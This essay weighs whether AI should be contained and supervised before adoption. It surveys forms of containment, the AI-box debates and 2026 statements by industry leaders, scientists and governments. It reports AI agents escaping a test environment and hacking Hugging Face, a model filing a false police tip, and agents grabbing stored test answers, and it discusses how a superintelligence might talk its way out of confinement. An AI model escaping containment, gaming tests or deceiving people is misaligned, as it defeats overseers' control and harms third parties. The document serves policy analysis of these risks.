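# Whether AI should be contained and supervised before it is adopted

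## What containing and supervising AI means, and how far the industry agrees on it

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach and affect, whatever it is trying to do. Supervising one means keeping people able to watch, correct and stop it. Many AI companies, scientists and governments say that developers should do both before releasing a system to the public, by building and testing it in an environment they control. People often call this keeping AI in a "cage".

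Calling an AI system "contained" leaves two independent questions open: how tightly it is restricted, and at what stage. The stage could be development, testing, limited use by a few customers, or general use. Two companies could therefore both truthfully say that they contain their AI while restricting it in very different ways. One might restrict a model tightly during testing and then sell it to everyone with hardly any restrictions. The other might release its product for general use on the first day but let it read a single database and do nothing else.

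Anyone who wants AI contained "before adoption" has to specify whether they mean containment during development or a condition for launch. In July 2026, AI systems under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that the model that led the break-in was an internal research model OpenAI never meant to release. A law requiring companies to prove a product safe before launch would not have applied to it.

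### Forms of supervision, from isolation to light monitoring

The table starts with the arrangements that leave a system least room and ends with those that leave it most.

| Form | What it is | What the system can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | The system has no connection to the internet or any outside network | The people in the room, and whatever they carry out of it |
| Sandbox | A closed computing environment in which a program can run without affecting anything outside | The inside of the sandbox, plus any channel the operators open |
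| Pre-release approval | A rule that a developer may not release a system until an authority has agreed | The developer's own staff and machines, until the authority agrees |
| Staged release | The developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it as evidence comes in | Those users and their systems |
| Regulatory sandbox | A legal scheme in which a firm tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's eye | Real customers, within the terms of the scheme |
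| Human oversight | An arrangement in which people can understand, check, overrule or stop a system | Whatever its permissions allow and no person vetoes |
| Shutdown mechanism | A means for an authorised person to pause or halt a running system | Everything within its permissions, until someone uses the mechanism |
| Monitoring | People or programs record what the system does and flag what looks wrong | Everything within its permissions |

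The order is rough. Human oversight covers half the scale, from a clerk who must approve each payment before it goes through to a manager who reads a summary once a week. The two kinds of sandbox also have little in common besides the name. In computing, a sandbox isolates a program from its surroundings. A regulatory sandbox is a set of temporary legal terms for a product that deals with the outside world from the start.

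Pre-release approval, staged release and the regulatory sandbox also differ from the other forms because they mostly determine when a system reaches the public. They leave open how tightly it is controlled afterwards, so an authority could approve a program with sweeping powers over its users' computers. In practice, developers combine several forms. Since 1 September 2026, according to Vonk, Anthropic has offered one variant of its model Claude Fable 5.1 only to approved organisations, which is a staged release. Each organisation then decides separately what the model can access.

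Every level of containment makes a program less useful, but how much less depends on what the program does. A program that answers questions loses little when it is cut off from outside systems, since users can still type questions and read the answers on a screen, but a program that books travel becomes useless because it can't make the bookings.

The main positions differ on how much of that loss to accept, and for how long. *Strict containment* would keep a capable system isolated until there is good evidence that it is safe to release. *Supervised adoption* would bring a system into use gradually, under oversight matched to the risk. *Early release* would get systems to users quickly and rely on liability, ordinary law and correction to deal with the harms. Some people doubt that containment and supervision can be the main safeguard, and put more weight on alignment, which means making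 a system's aims and behaviour match what people intend.

### From confined programs to agents

Concern about programs leaking information predates modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of ensuring that a program written by someone else, such as one that calculates a tax bill, does not pass on a customer's private data. He noted that the program could keep a copy for its owner, hide the information in its invoice, or vary its load on the computer in a pattern that another program on the same machine can observe. Engineers can block the leaks they think of, but it is harder to block leaks through channels that nobody designed to carry information.

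In Lampson's problem, the adversary is whoever wrote the program, which has no aims of its own. Security engineers of that decade drew practical rules from such problems, and people still use them. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, bases his proposals for AI on one of these rules: no program should be able to bypass or interfere with whatever enforces its permissions.

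When people applied the problem to AI, the program itself became the possible adversary. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confinement would not work against a mind much faster than ours. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner would surely come up with useful advice for the captors that would also let the prisoner escape.

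In the 2000s this grew into the "AI box" debates, held largely online, about whether a very intelligent program could talk its way out of a sealed computer if it could only exchange text with one human gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried this as a role-play in 2002. He played the AI, volunteers played the gatekeeper, and in the first two games the gatekeeper agreed to let him out. Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private, so the games are weak evidence about real machines, but they did get across that containment depends partly on the person talking to the AI.

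Pramuk's *Make AI Machines Safe Before Smart, Experts Say* brought the demand that control come first to a business audience in 2015. It reported an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, who wanted researchers to solve "the control problem" before anyone worked out how to make machines really intelligent. He also said that developers should have safety and control measures in place before machines as intelligent as humans came into widespread use, which he did not think was imminent. This second deadline is later, so developers could meet it even if they missed the first. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the same story that people should not hold back progress but should do the research needed to proceed carefully.

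For some years after that, the question stayed fairly theoretical, because the AI products most people used produced text, pictures or recommendations, and a person decided what to do with them. That changed with agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running programs or making purchases. In an interview of 14 October 2026, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* ("Zhou Hongyi on AI"), Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, compared the model to a brain and said the agent gives it hands and feet. A bare model makes up facts when it goes wrong, but an agent may be operating a production line at the time.

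Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, uses the same shift to explain why he changed his mind about timing. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He compares slowing down to study their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong.

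Nadella is concerned that companies let AI systems see their most sensitive data and take important actions for them without understanding those systems. Engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal settings. His post followed a series of disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI about models acting in unintended ways. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) mentions several hacks and an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip in a police homicide case.

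Containing an agent therefore prevents more harm than containing earlier AI did, but it also sacrifices more usefulness. A contained agent is close to useless because containment removes the access that makes it worth buying.

### What industry leaders and governments said in 2026

Many powerful people called for restraint in AI within a few months of each other, but they did not all want to restrain the same thing. By the autumn of 2026, it was nonetheless common to hear that the industry agreed on the need for restraint. Sorting the statements by what each speaker wanted to restrain helps show where they differed.

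The statements that drew the most attention were about the pace of development. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but left open whether it should be slowed.

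Amodei went further on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

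Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, put the news into a headline that is fair but easy to misread. Amodei explicitly did not ask anyone to halt training or technical progress. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders should confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Every company building frontier models (the most capable general models of the moment) gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and look at how the company trains its models as well as at the finished product.
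- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. As Vonk notes, the other two are requests addressed to everyone else.

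*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), written for the Associated Press, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Altman, too, said that pacing does not mean stopping. He expected progress to remain rapid, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have real costs. The article also lists Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with both, among the leaders who said that development needs to slow down. It does not quote him or describe a plan, so his inclusion makes the agreement broader without adding to its content.

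These three wanted to slow the rate at which new capabilities arrive. None of them was asking for containment in the ordinary sense, since a slower lab could still release every model it finishes.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has talked about both the release of AI systems and the testing before it. His company makes the chips on which most leading AI systems run. His remarks look contradictory at first. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but some weeks later he told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also called fears of an existential threat unscientific (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

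Yet on 23 September, in a podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Huang set what sounds like the strictest condition of anyone. He compared the labs to a company building a robotaxi whose engineers have no idea how to make it meet road safety standards, and said such a company should not ship the car. If the labs say there is simply no way to contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have ..." (Dellinger, 2026, *Jensen Huang Says if AI Companies Can't Contain Their Models*).

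The two halves fit together once one sees that Huang does not believe the "if". Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports how he analysed the Hugging Face incident, as a pair of engineering problems. Testers had to isolate and sandbox their agents properly, and they had to tell the software which routes to its objective were off limits. Both are solvable, on this view, with enough effort. Nvidia puts about 80% of its own work into verification and 20% into design, Huang said, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, and he expected that balance to flip. So his threat to close the labs commits him to very little. It applies only in a world that he thinks we are not in. (Someone who thinks containment really is failing could take him at his word and reach a drastic conclusion.)

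Nadella's post of 10 October concerns an even later stage, the use of AI inside companies that have already bought it. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote. He compares this to managing insider risk, a security term for the danger from people who already have legitimate access. A bank limits what its treasurer can do alone and keeps a record of what the treasurer does, even though it doesn't think the treasurer is a thief. Nadella would treat frontier models the same way, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

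Constantin (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. Important outcomes should not depend on a single model, and no model should check its own work. Each meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. Companies should keep testing the whole system, including how it handles failures and attacks. They should decide for themselves what a model may access, and audit it without relying on the model. An authorised person should be able to stop a model mid-task. When something fails, the people affected should hear about it quickly.

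This list is demanding, but it is a guide to using AI now, and Nadella does not suggest that customers wait. He explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment and asks how a business can run a system that it has no good reason to trust. In the terms of the table above, he combines human oversight, monitoring and a shutdown mechanism with limits on access.

Zhou reaches a similar conclusion from a gloomier premise. In the TMTPost interview, he said that loss of control over AI is certain and that the only open question is how much harm it does, since an escaped tiger is more dangerous than an escaped pet mouse. He argues that an agent needs a goal to be useful, and that a strong enough goal overrides the moral training developers add afterwards. He said that in 360's own safety tests, an agent that came across the answers stored elsewhere on the disk would always go for them first. He proposes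 giving a company's thousands of agents a set of AI "guards", so that staff can observe the agents, stop them and close the sandbox at any time. He also advises companies to start with staff training and personal productivity tools, and to leave core production systems for later.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and now an investor, argued for putting more resources into testing whether models are reliable and secure than into extending what they can do. In the interview, published on 29 September as Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026), he said the Hugging Face incident worried him because nobody had designed the model with malicious intent. He cited nuclear power as an example of a field where most research funding now goes to safety, but said AI is harder to police. Nuclear tests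 and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismic stations can detect. Software leaves no comparable traces, and its makers are companies all over the world that put commercial success first.

China's president spoke before any of these executives. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered in Shanghai on 17 July, calls for AI to be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control" through laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Most of these measures sit towards the lighter end of the scale, and Xi did not mention isolating systems or holding any back from use. The first of his four points called for open source, collaboration and wider application in industry, and he wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". The speech as a whole is about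 spreading AI, through 5,000 training places for developing countries, cooperation centres with six regional blocs and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

The US government did not join in. Yicai's editorial of 23 September, *科学释义AI安全，守护AI生态健康发展* (2026) (roughly, "A scientific reading of AI safety"), reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his policy was to encourage AI, not restrict it, and that he rejected international agreements to control it. The editorial also opposed slowing AI down, and compared the fear of runaway AI to early fears of the steam engine and the car.

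### Where the agreement stops

Nearly everyone quoted above, including Huang and Xi, could endorse the sentence "AI should be safe and controllable". This agreement is real and has some value, since by October 2026 few industry leaders were saying publicly that control does not matter. But a few chief executives don't represent the whole industry. The closest thing to a count of opinion across the industry is the July statement, and its signatories endorsed only building tools for a slowdown that might never happen. The leaders also disagree on anything more specific than the general principle that AI should be safe and controllable.

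The first disagreement is over isolation. None of the company leaders takes the strict-containment position, under which a capable system stays isolated until there is good evidence for letting it out. Huang comes closest, since he wants proper sandboxes during testing and no launch without control, but he regards both as ordinary engineering that companies can proceed with. Amodei would slow the arrival of new capabilities. Nadella would let models into a business's core operations and set boundaries around them there. The people who want international standards specifically for containment are mostly outside the companies. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October open letter from roughly 400 scientists who take this view.

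Nadella and Zhou make similar proposals, but they disagree on how far to rely on AI to control other AI. Zhou holds that any defense can be broken and that only other AI systems can fight an AI that has escaped control. Nadella accepts that models can test and check one another, but warns that without other safeguards this leaves one opaque model, inside an opaque layer of software, watched by another opaque model. He wants the final limits to be conventional software and human decisions, outside any model. Human intervention may be too slow if Zhou is right about speed. Nadella's warning implies that Zhou's defensive AI systems would also need supervision.

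Industry leaders disagree more openly about whether safety measures should be compulsory. Amodei wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Altman would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, but said that OpenAI does not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Huang found the idea of such exemptions baffling. He told Klein that he had never before come across companies wanting competition and liability rules waived before they could control their own speed, and said that nobody was forcing the labs to ship untested products. The labs' employees dispute this in a letter that had more than 1,300 signatures by late September, describing intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. Huang did support outside safety auditors, and according to Dong, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he does not oppose regulation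 as such.

Zhang thinks that self-restraint by individual companies or countries cannot work, and calls for supervision across borders. Xi also wants global rules, with a larger role for the United Nations, but he also objected to countries "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan for another reason. Huamani and Chan report that he fears a few powerful labs in one country would write the rules for everybody, protected by a waiver from competition law.

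Even the one firm commitment, the embedded evaluators, is voluntary so far. Vonk observes that Anthropic chooses whom to invite and writes the contract. The company may remove commercially sensitive or security-sensitive material from what the evaluators publish, though it has promised not to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press. She said the arrangement remains under companies' control until they settle and publish the terms.

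Industry leaders also differ widely on who should bear the costs and other burdens of AI safety. Nadella puts responsibility on the company that deploys the model, since a provider's assurances do not relieve the customer of it. The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) infers that cost and liability then sit with buyers, and adds that Microsoft is the world's biggest seller of workplace AI. Huang puts the cost on the labs, which face civil and perhaps criminal liability if they ship something unsafe. Altman accepts that safety work will slow his own company. Amodei would have all the competitors slow down at once, so that the labs gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A firm that buys an agent from a lab would carry most of the burden under Nadella's scheme and relatively little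 under Huang's.

Each proposal suits the interests of whoever is making it. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and a coordinated pace would tend to preserve their lead. Both have also been preparing share sales that could break records, according to Huamani and Chan, although OpenAI has postponed its sale beyond this year while it works on safety. Zhou suspects that the American labs want conditions strict enough to keep latecomers out, much as the nuclear powers took up non-proliferation once they had the bomb. He also suspects that the labs hope for tighter sanctions on China. By Zhou's account, Huang objects because everyone building AI buys Huang's chips. Dong reports that Huang expects demand for computing to grow perhaps a billionfold. Even the safety work Huang recommends would run on Nvidia's hardware, and he thinks the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Zhou sells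 protection against rogue AI, so calling rogue AI inevitable could help his business.

These people's interests make their agreement weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it against their own advantage, but don't make their conclusion false. Zhou says the danger is real, though he finds some of the American stories exaggerated. Altman comes closest to agreeing against his own interest when he admits that OpenAI will lose something by pacing itself, though it will lose less if its rivals do the same.

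On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models, as the Yicai editorial noted the next day. Zhou calls this sort of thing stepping on the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. The criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei had said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting, and a model released in late September was in preparation long before. But the releases do show how little anyone had committed to by then when they spoke of a "slowdown". Neither company had promised to hold back a finished model or named a rate of progress that it would not exceed.

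## The case for strict containment first

On 13 October 2026, 420 scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which asks for strict containment of one class of AI models, at least to begin with. The signatories come from 34 countries (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Many of the others, such as the Stanford cryptographer Dan Boneh, work on computer security. David Lie of the University of Toronto said the group drafted the letter after talking with people in AI and computer security (Riehl, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

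By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as the Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026) recounts. The signatories describe two ways to read these events. One is that the models behaved unpredictably, which calls for better alignment. The other is that the companies neglected ordinary cybersecurity, and that stronger sandboxes would have prevented the break-ins. The signatories think both fixes are necessary, so they ask for more alignment research as well as better containment. Unless practices change immediately, they expect further incidents to do far more damage to critical infrastructure. They make three recommendations:

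- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt "high-assurance containment systems", and should initially keep such models behind an air gap by default.
- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that sets standards for looser arrangements, such as those that let a model use the internet. The body should also record containment failures.
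- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The first recommendation applies only to models that can carry out cyberattacks, which would start out air-gapped. The signatories expect some of these models to connect to the internet later, with permissions that depend on how well people can predict their behaviour. However, they don't define "cyber-capable" or say what evidence would justify removing an air gap. The missing definition matters because a general model that is good at programming is usually also good at finding flaws in programs, so a broad reading of the term would cover most frontier models.

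The proposed body is also weaker than the word "regulator" in BetaKit's headline suggests, since the signatories don't ask for it to have the power to license or block a model. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would go further and regulate releases, Riehl reports. Compulsory reporting is the bigger change, because the safety measures that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to in a White House accord a month earlier were voluntary. The accord had no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Reuters.

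### The argument in four steps

The letter is short and gives only part of the reasoning behind strict containment. Combined with what other advocates have written, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers cannot yet predict what a capable AI system will do.
2. Some of the harm that such a system could do is irreversible.
3. Isolation limits the harm without requiring anyone to know the system's aims.
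4. So a capable system should stay isolated until its developer has shown that it is safe to let out. The developer carries the burden of proof, and critics do not have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first premise has a modest version and an ambitious one. The signatories of the open letter hold the modest version, that people's ability to predict a model's actions is "currently limited". The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defended the ambitious version in the magazine *Nautilus*, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. They argue that to control a very intelligent system, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In their view, nobody can reliably explain or predict the choices of today's "black box" systems, so nobody can verify the explanations and predictions either. They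 add that people could never predict what a superintelligence would do, because that would require equal intelligence.

Strict containment needs only the modest version. The ambitious one could undermine it, because Yampolskiy and Hunt also think a superintelligence would anticipate every attempt to switch it off. Someone who can't guess a chess grandmaster's next move can still be sure it will be legal. Containment similarly depends on knowing the limits on what a system can do. Whether people have that knowledge about a capable AI system depends on how well the containment is built.

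The evidence for the second premise is mostly forecasts. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that humanity may get only one chance with a system that escapes control, because people could no longer correct their mistake. They add that AI is hard to stop from spreading because it is code and runs wherever there is enough computing power. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but their opinions are weak evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. The break-ins of 2026 hit individual organisations and were far less severe than damage that a society could not recover from. They do show that a model can cause harm outside its test environment before anyone has decided to release it.

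The third premise makes containment attractive as a first step. An air gap works the same way whether a model has bad aims, has misunderstood its instructions or is following a criminal's orders. People can therefore agree on containment while disagreeing about almost everything else. Reuters reports that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. Even if he is right, an engineer would recommend better sandboxes.

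Druzin and colleagues separate two problems, control and alignment. A powerful system with the wrong aims may misbehave, and people can correct it only if they keep control of it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also wants companies to put containment before alignment, according to LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Warns Industry Against Rushing AI Development*. But he is talking about which problem to work on first, and he doesn't promise to keep every capable system isolated until someone has solved both. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he writes that a self-improving superintelligence would need containing and aligning "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity".

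The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Someone could accept those three and still think that a system's benefits justify the risk, or that critics should have to produce some evidence of danger before anyone holds it back. The argument also needs a rule about what to do when nobody knows how large a risk is, which its advocates usually take from environmental law.

### Two versions of the precautionary principle

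The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious possible harm before they have proof that it will happen. Environmental lawyers developed it for cases such as pollution, where the damage could become permanent before the evidence was conclusive. During the climate negotiations of the early 1990s, when scientists were less sure that people were causing global warming, a representative of the small island states said they could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

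*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes two versions of the principle, one weaker than the other. The weaker version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this version, governments can't use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but they can still weigh costs, and nobody has to prove that an activity is safe.

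A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists set out the strong version of the precautionary principle in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration. They wanted precautions even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and said that whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature similarly says that activities should not go ahead until people fully understand their potential adverse effects.

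The full argument for strict containment depends on the strong version of the precautionary principle, because its fourth step puts the burden of proof on the developer. Yampolskiy and Hunt take the principle to require "positive proof of safety" before anyone uses a new technology in the real world. The open letter can be defended with a much weaker version. An air gap for hacking-capable models under test and a register of failures are both fairly cheap precautions against a serious risk, so governments could justify them under the Rio wording. A reader who rejects the strong version therefore still has a reason to support most of what the 420 scientists asked for.

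International law does not yet support the strong version, which puts the burden of proof on developers. Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, argue that states have a duty to regulate AI's threat to human survival and that reversing the burden of proof makes sense. But they acknowledge that the reversal lacks enough international support, and they cite a 2010 judgment in which the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. The clearest precedents are in particular treaties. For example, a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous.

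Their best argument for the reversal comes from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent in a case before the same court over French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party causing a danger often holds most of the information about it. If the public bears the burden of proof, it has to make its case with evidence that the other side holds. This applies well to AI companies, which know how they trained a model and what it did in tests, while outsiders mostly know what the companies choose to publish. But the same argument would also justify compulsory disclosure, a less drastic measure that would give the public much of the evidence it lacks without making the developer prove anything.

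A weaker legal reading of precaution permits governments to restrict an activity but does not require them to. The World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled in a case about asbestos that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted to restrict frontier models could rely on Hinton and Bengio even though LeCun disagrees with them.

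### A worked proposal with five tiers

The open letter specifies where companies should keep a model, but not what they would have to show before letting it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) attempts to fill that gap. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies. Its July 2026 newsletter called the Hugging Face break-in *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026).

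The institute sorts AI systems into tiers by three properties. A system is strong in *autonomy* if it can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It is strong in *generality* if it has a wide scope, including tasks that nobody specifically trained it for. It is strong in *intelligence* if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A system's tier is the number of these properties it is strong in, except for tier 4, which depends on computing power alone.

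| Tier | What triggers it | What the developer needs before training | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set number |
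| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including that people can control it and that it has a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ computing operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ a second in use | A ban applies until an international agreement lifts it | The same ban |

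The institute put AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in tier 1 because it beats any human at that task but does nothing else and doesn't act on its own. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in tier 1, because it could attempt almost anything but did most of it unreliably. The institute put OpenAI's o3, which was new in early 2025, in tier 2 as both general and expert. Today's agents can also work through long tasks without supervision, so by these definitions the strongest of them would probably be in tier 3.

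The higher tiers cover training as well as launch. A developer of a tier 3 system needs approval of its safety and security plan before training starts, which is early enough to cover the test environment. A rule that applied only at launch would have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The standard of evidence rises from an inspection in tier 1 to a quantitative measure in tier 2 and a proof in tier 3. The Future of Life Institute says society already treats dangerous products this way, citing the approval of medicines and American nuclear power plants, which must submit a study putting the risk of a meltdown below one in a million per year. The comparison with reactors is fair in principle, but it is optimistic to expect a similar estimate for a language model. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves fail and how those failures combine.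 A language model has no such list of parts, and the worrying failures include behaviour nobody has thought to test for.

Tier 3 is harder still. The developer would have to prove, among other things, that the system will never resist being turned off. The institute doesn't expect anyone to prove this about a large neural network directly. It hopes instead that AI systems will soon be able to write conventional programs that do the same work, along with proofs that those programs meet their specifications. Companies would then release the programs and keep the network in the laboratory. Until that works, tier 3 effectively bans releasing the most capable kind of agent. The institute thinks little would be lost, because controllable tools for specific problems could provide almost all the benefits. Tier 4 is an outright ban, in keeping with wider calls to prohibit superintelligence.

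### The objection that every choice is risky

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best-known attack on the strong precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he objects that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it is too cautious. If people must avoid every step that creates a risk of harm, they can't allow a new technology, but they can't ban or strictly regulate it either, because those steps create risks too. Applied to AI, the principle forbids releasing a model that might attack hospitals' computers, but it also forbids isolating a model that might find the flaws in those computers before a criminal does.

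Sunstein thinks the principle looks usable only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Both habits could affect opinions about containment. A break-in by an AI agent makes headlines, but nobody reports on the useful work that a model would have done if it hadn't been isolated.

The usual reply is to limit the principle to irreversible harm, and Sunstein himself later proposed a version of this narrower principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. He borrows the idea from finance, where an option is a right that someone buys now and may or may not use. He also supports special precautions against the worst case when the outcome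 could be catastrophic.

This reply resolves the deadlock when releasing a system is permanent and holding it back is not. A company can release an isolated model next year if the tests go well, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Keeping the option to release it may therefore be worth the value lost during the year. The reply is less persuasive for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, since the developer can withdraw it, although it may by then have done permanent damage. It is also less persuasive where delay does permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients whom an AI-designed treatment would have saved. Advocates of strict containment therefore still have to weigh the harms of delay against those of release, but they have a reason to give extra weight to irreversible harm and to limit the rule to systems that could cause it. The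 signatories of the open letter limited theirs in much this way, by asking for air gaps only around models that can hack.

### The objection that nobody can prove safety

If it is impossible to prove that a system is safe, then "isolated until proven safe" means isolated for ever. Some people who want strict rules agree that the proof is impossible. Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that the control problem has no solution for a self-improving AI, and conclude that companies should stop and that merely probable safety is not good enough. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a "reassuring answer" about how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe.

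Most advocates reply by asking for a safety case, which is less than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the standard definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The method comes from industries where failures kill people, and has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and update it until the system goes out of service.

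In a safety case, a developer divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each can be tested. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this for the claim that a model, with its safeguards in place, does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. Part of the argument is that the developer would notice a growing danger and fix it in time. The example allows one month for this, a figure it describes as arbitrary. Because the assumption is stated openly, critics can challenge it, but the argument is only as good as guesses of this kind.

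Someone also has to choose the threshold. Under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes, a regulator sets maximum levels of risk and the developer argues that its product stays within them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise leaves governments to decide how much risk is tolerable and requires developers to demonstrate that they are below that level. The burden of proof stays on developers, as it does under the strong precautionary principle, but the standard drops from certainty to an argument good enough to convince an informed sceptic.

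The rule can still be very strict. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) applies it to an imagined single project to build AI with human-level general ability. The technical teams would have to make a safety case to the board before passing each of a series of checkpoints. If they couldn't, the project would stop there, even if the only reason was that nobody yet knew how. But the paper also acknowledges that a conclusive case for a very advanced model may be impossible before anyone has trained it. Developers would then have to build the system to find out whether it is safe, so they would first need a safety case for the place where they build and test it.

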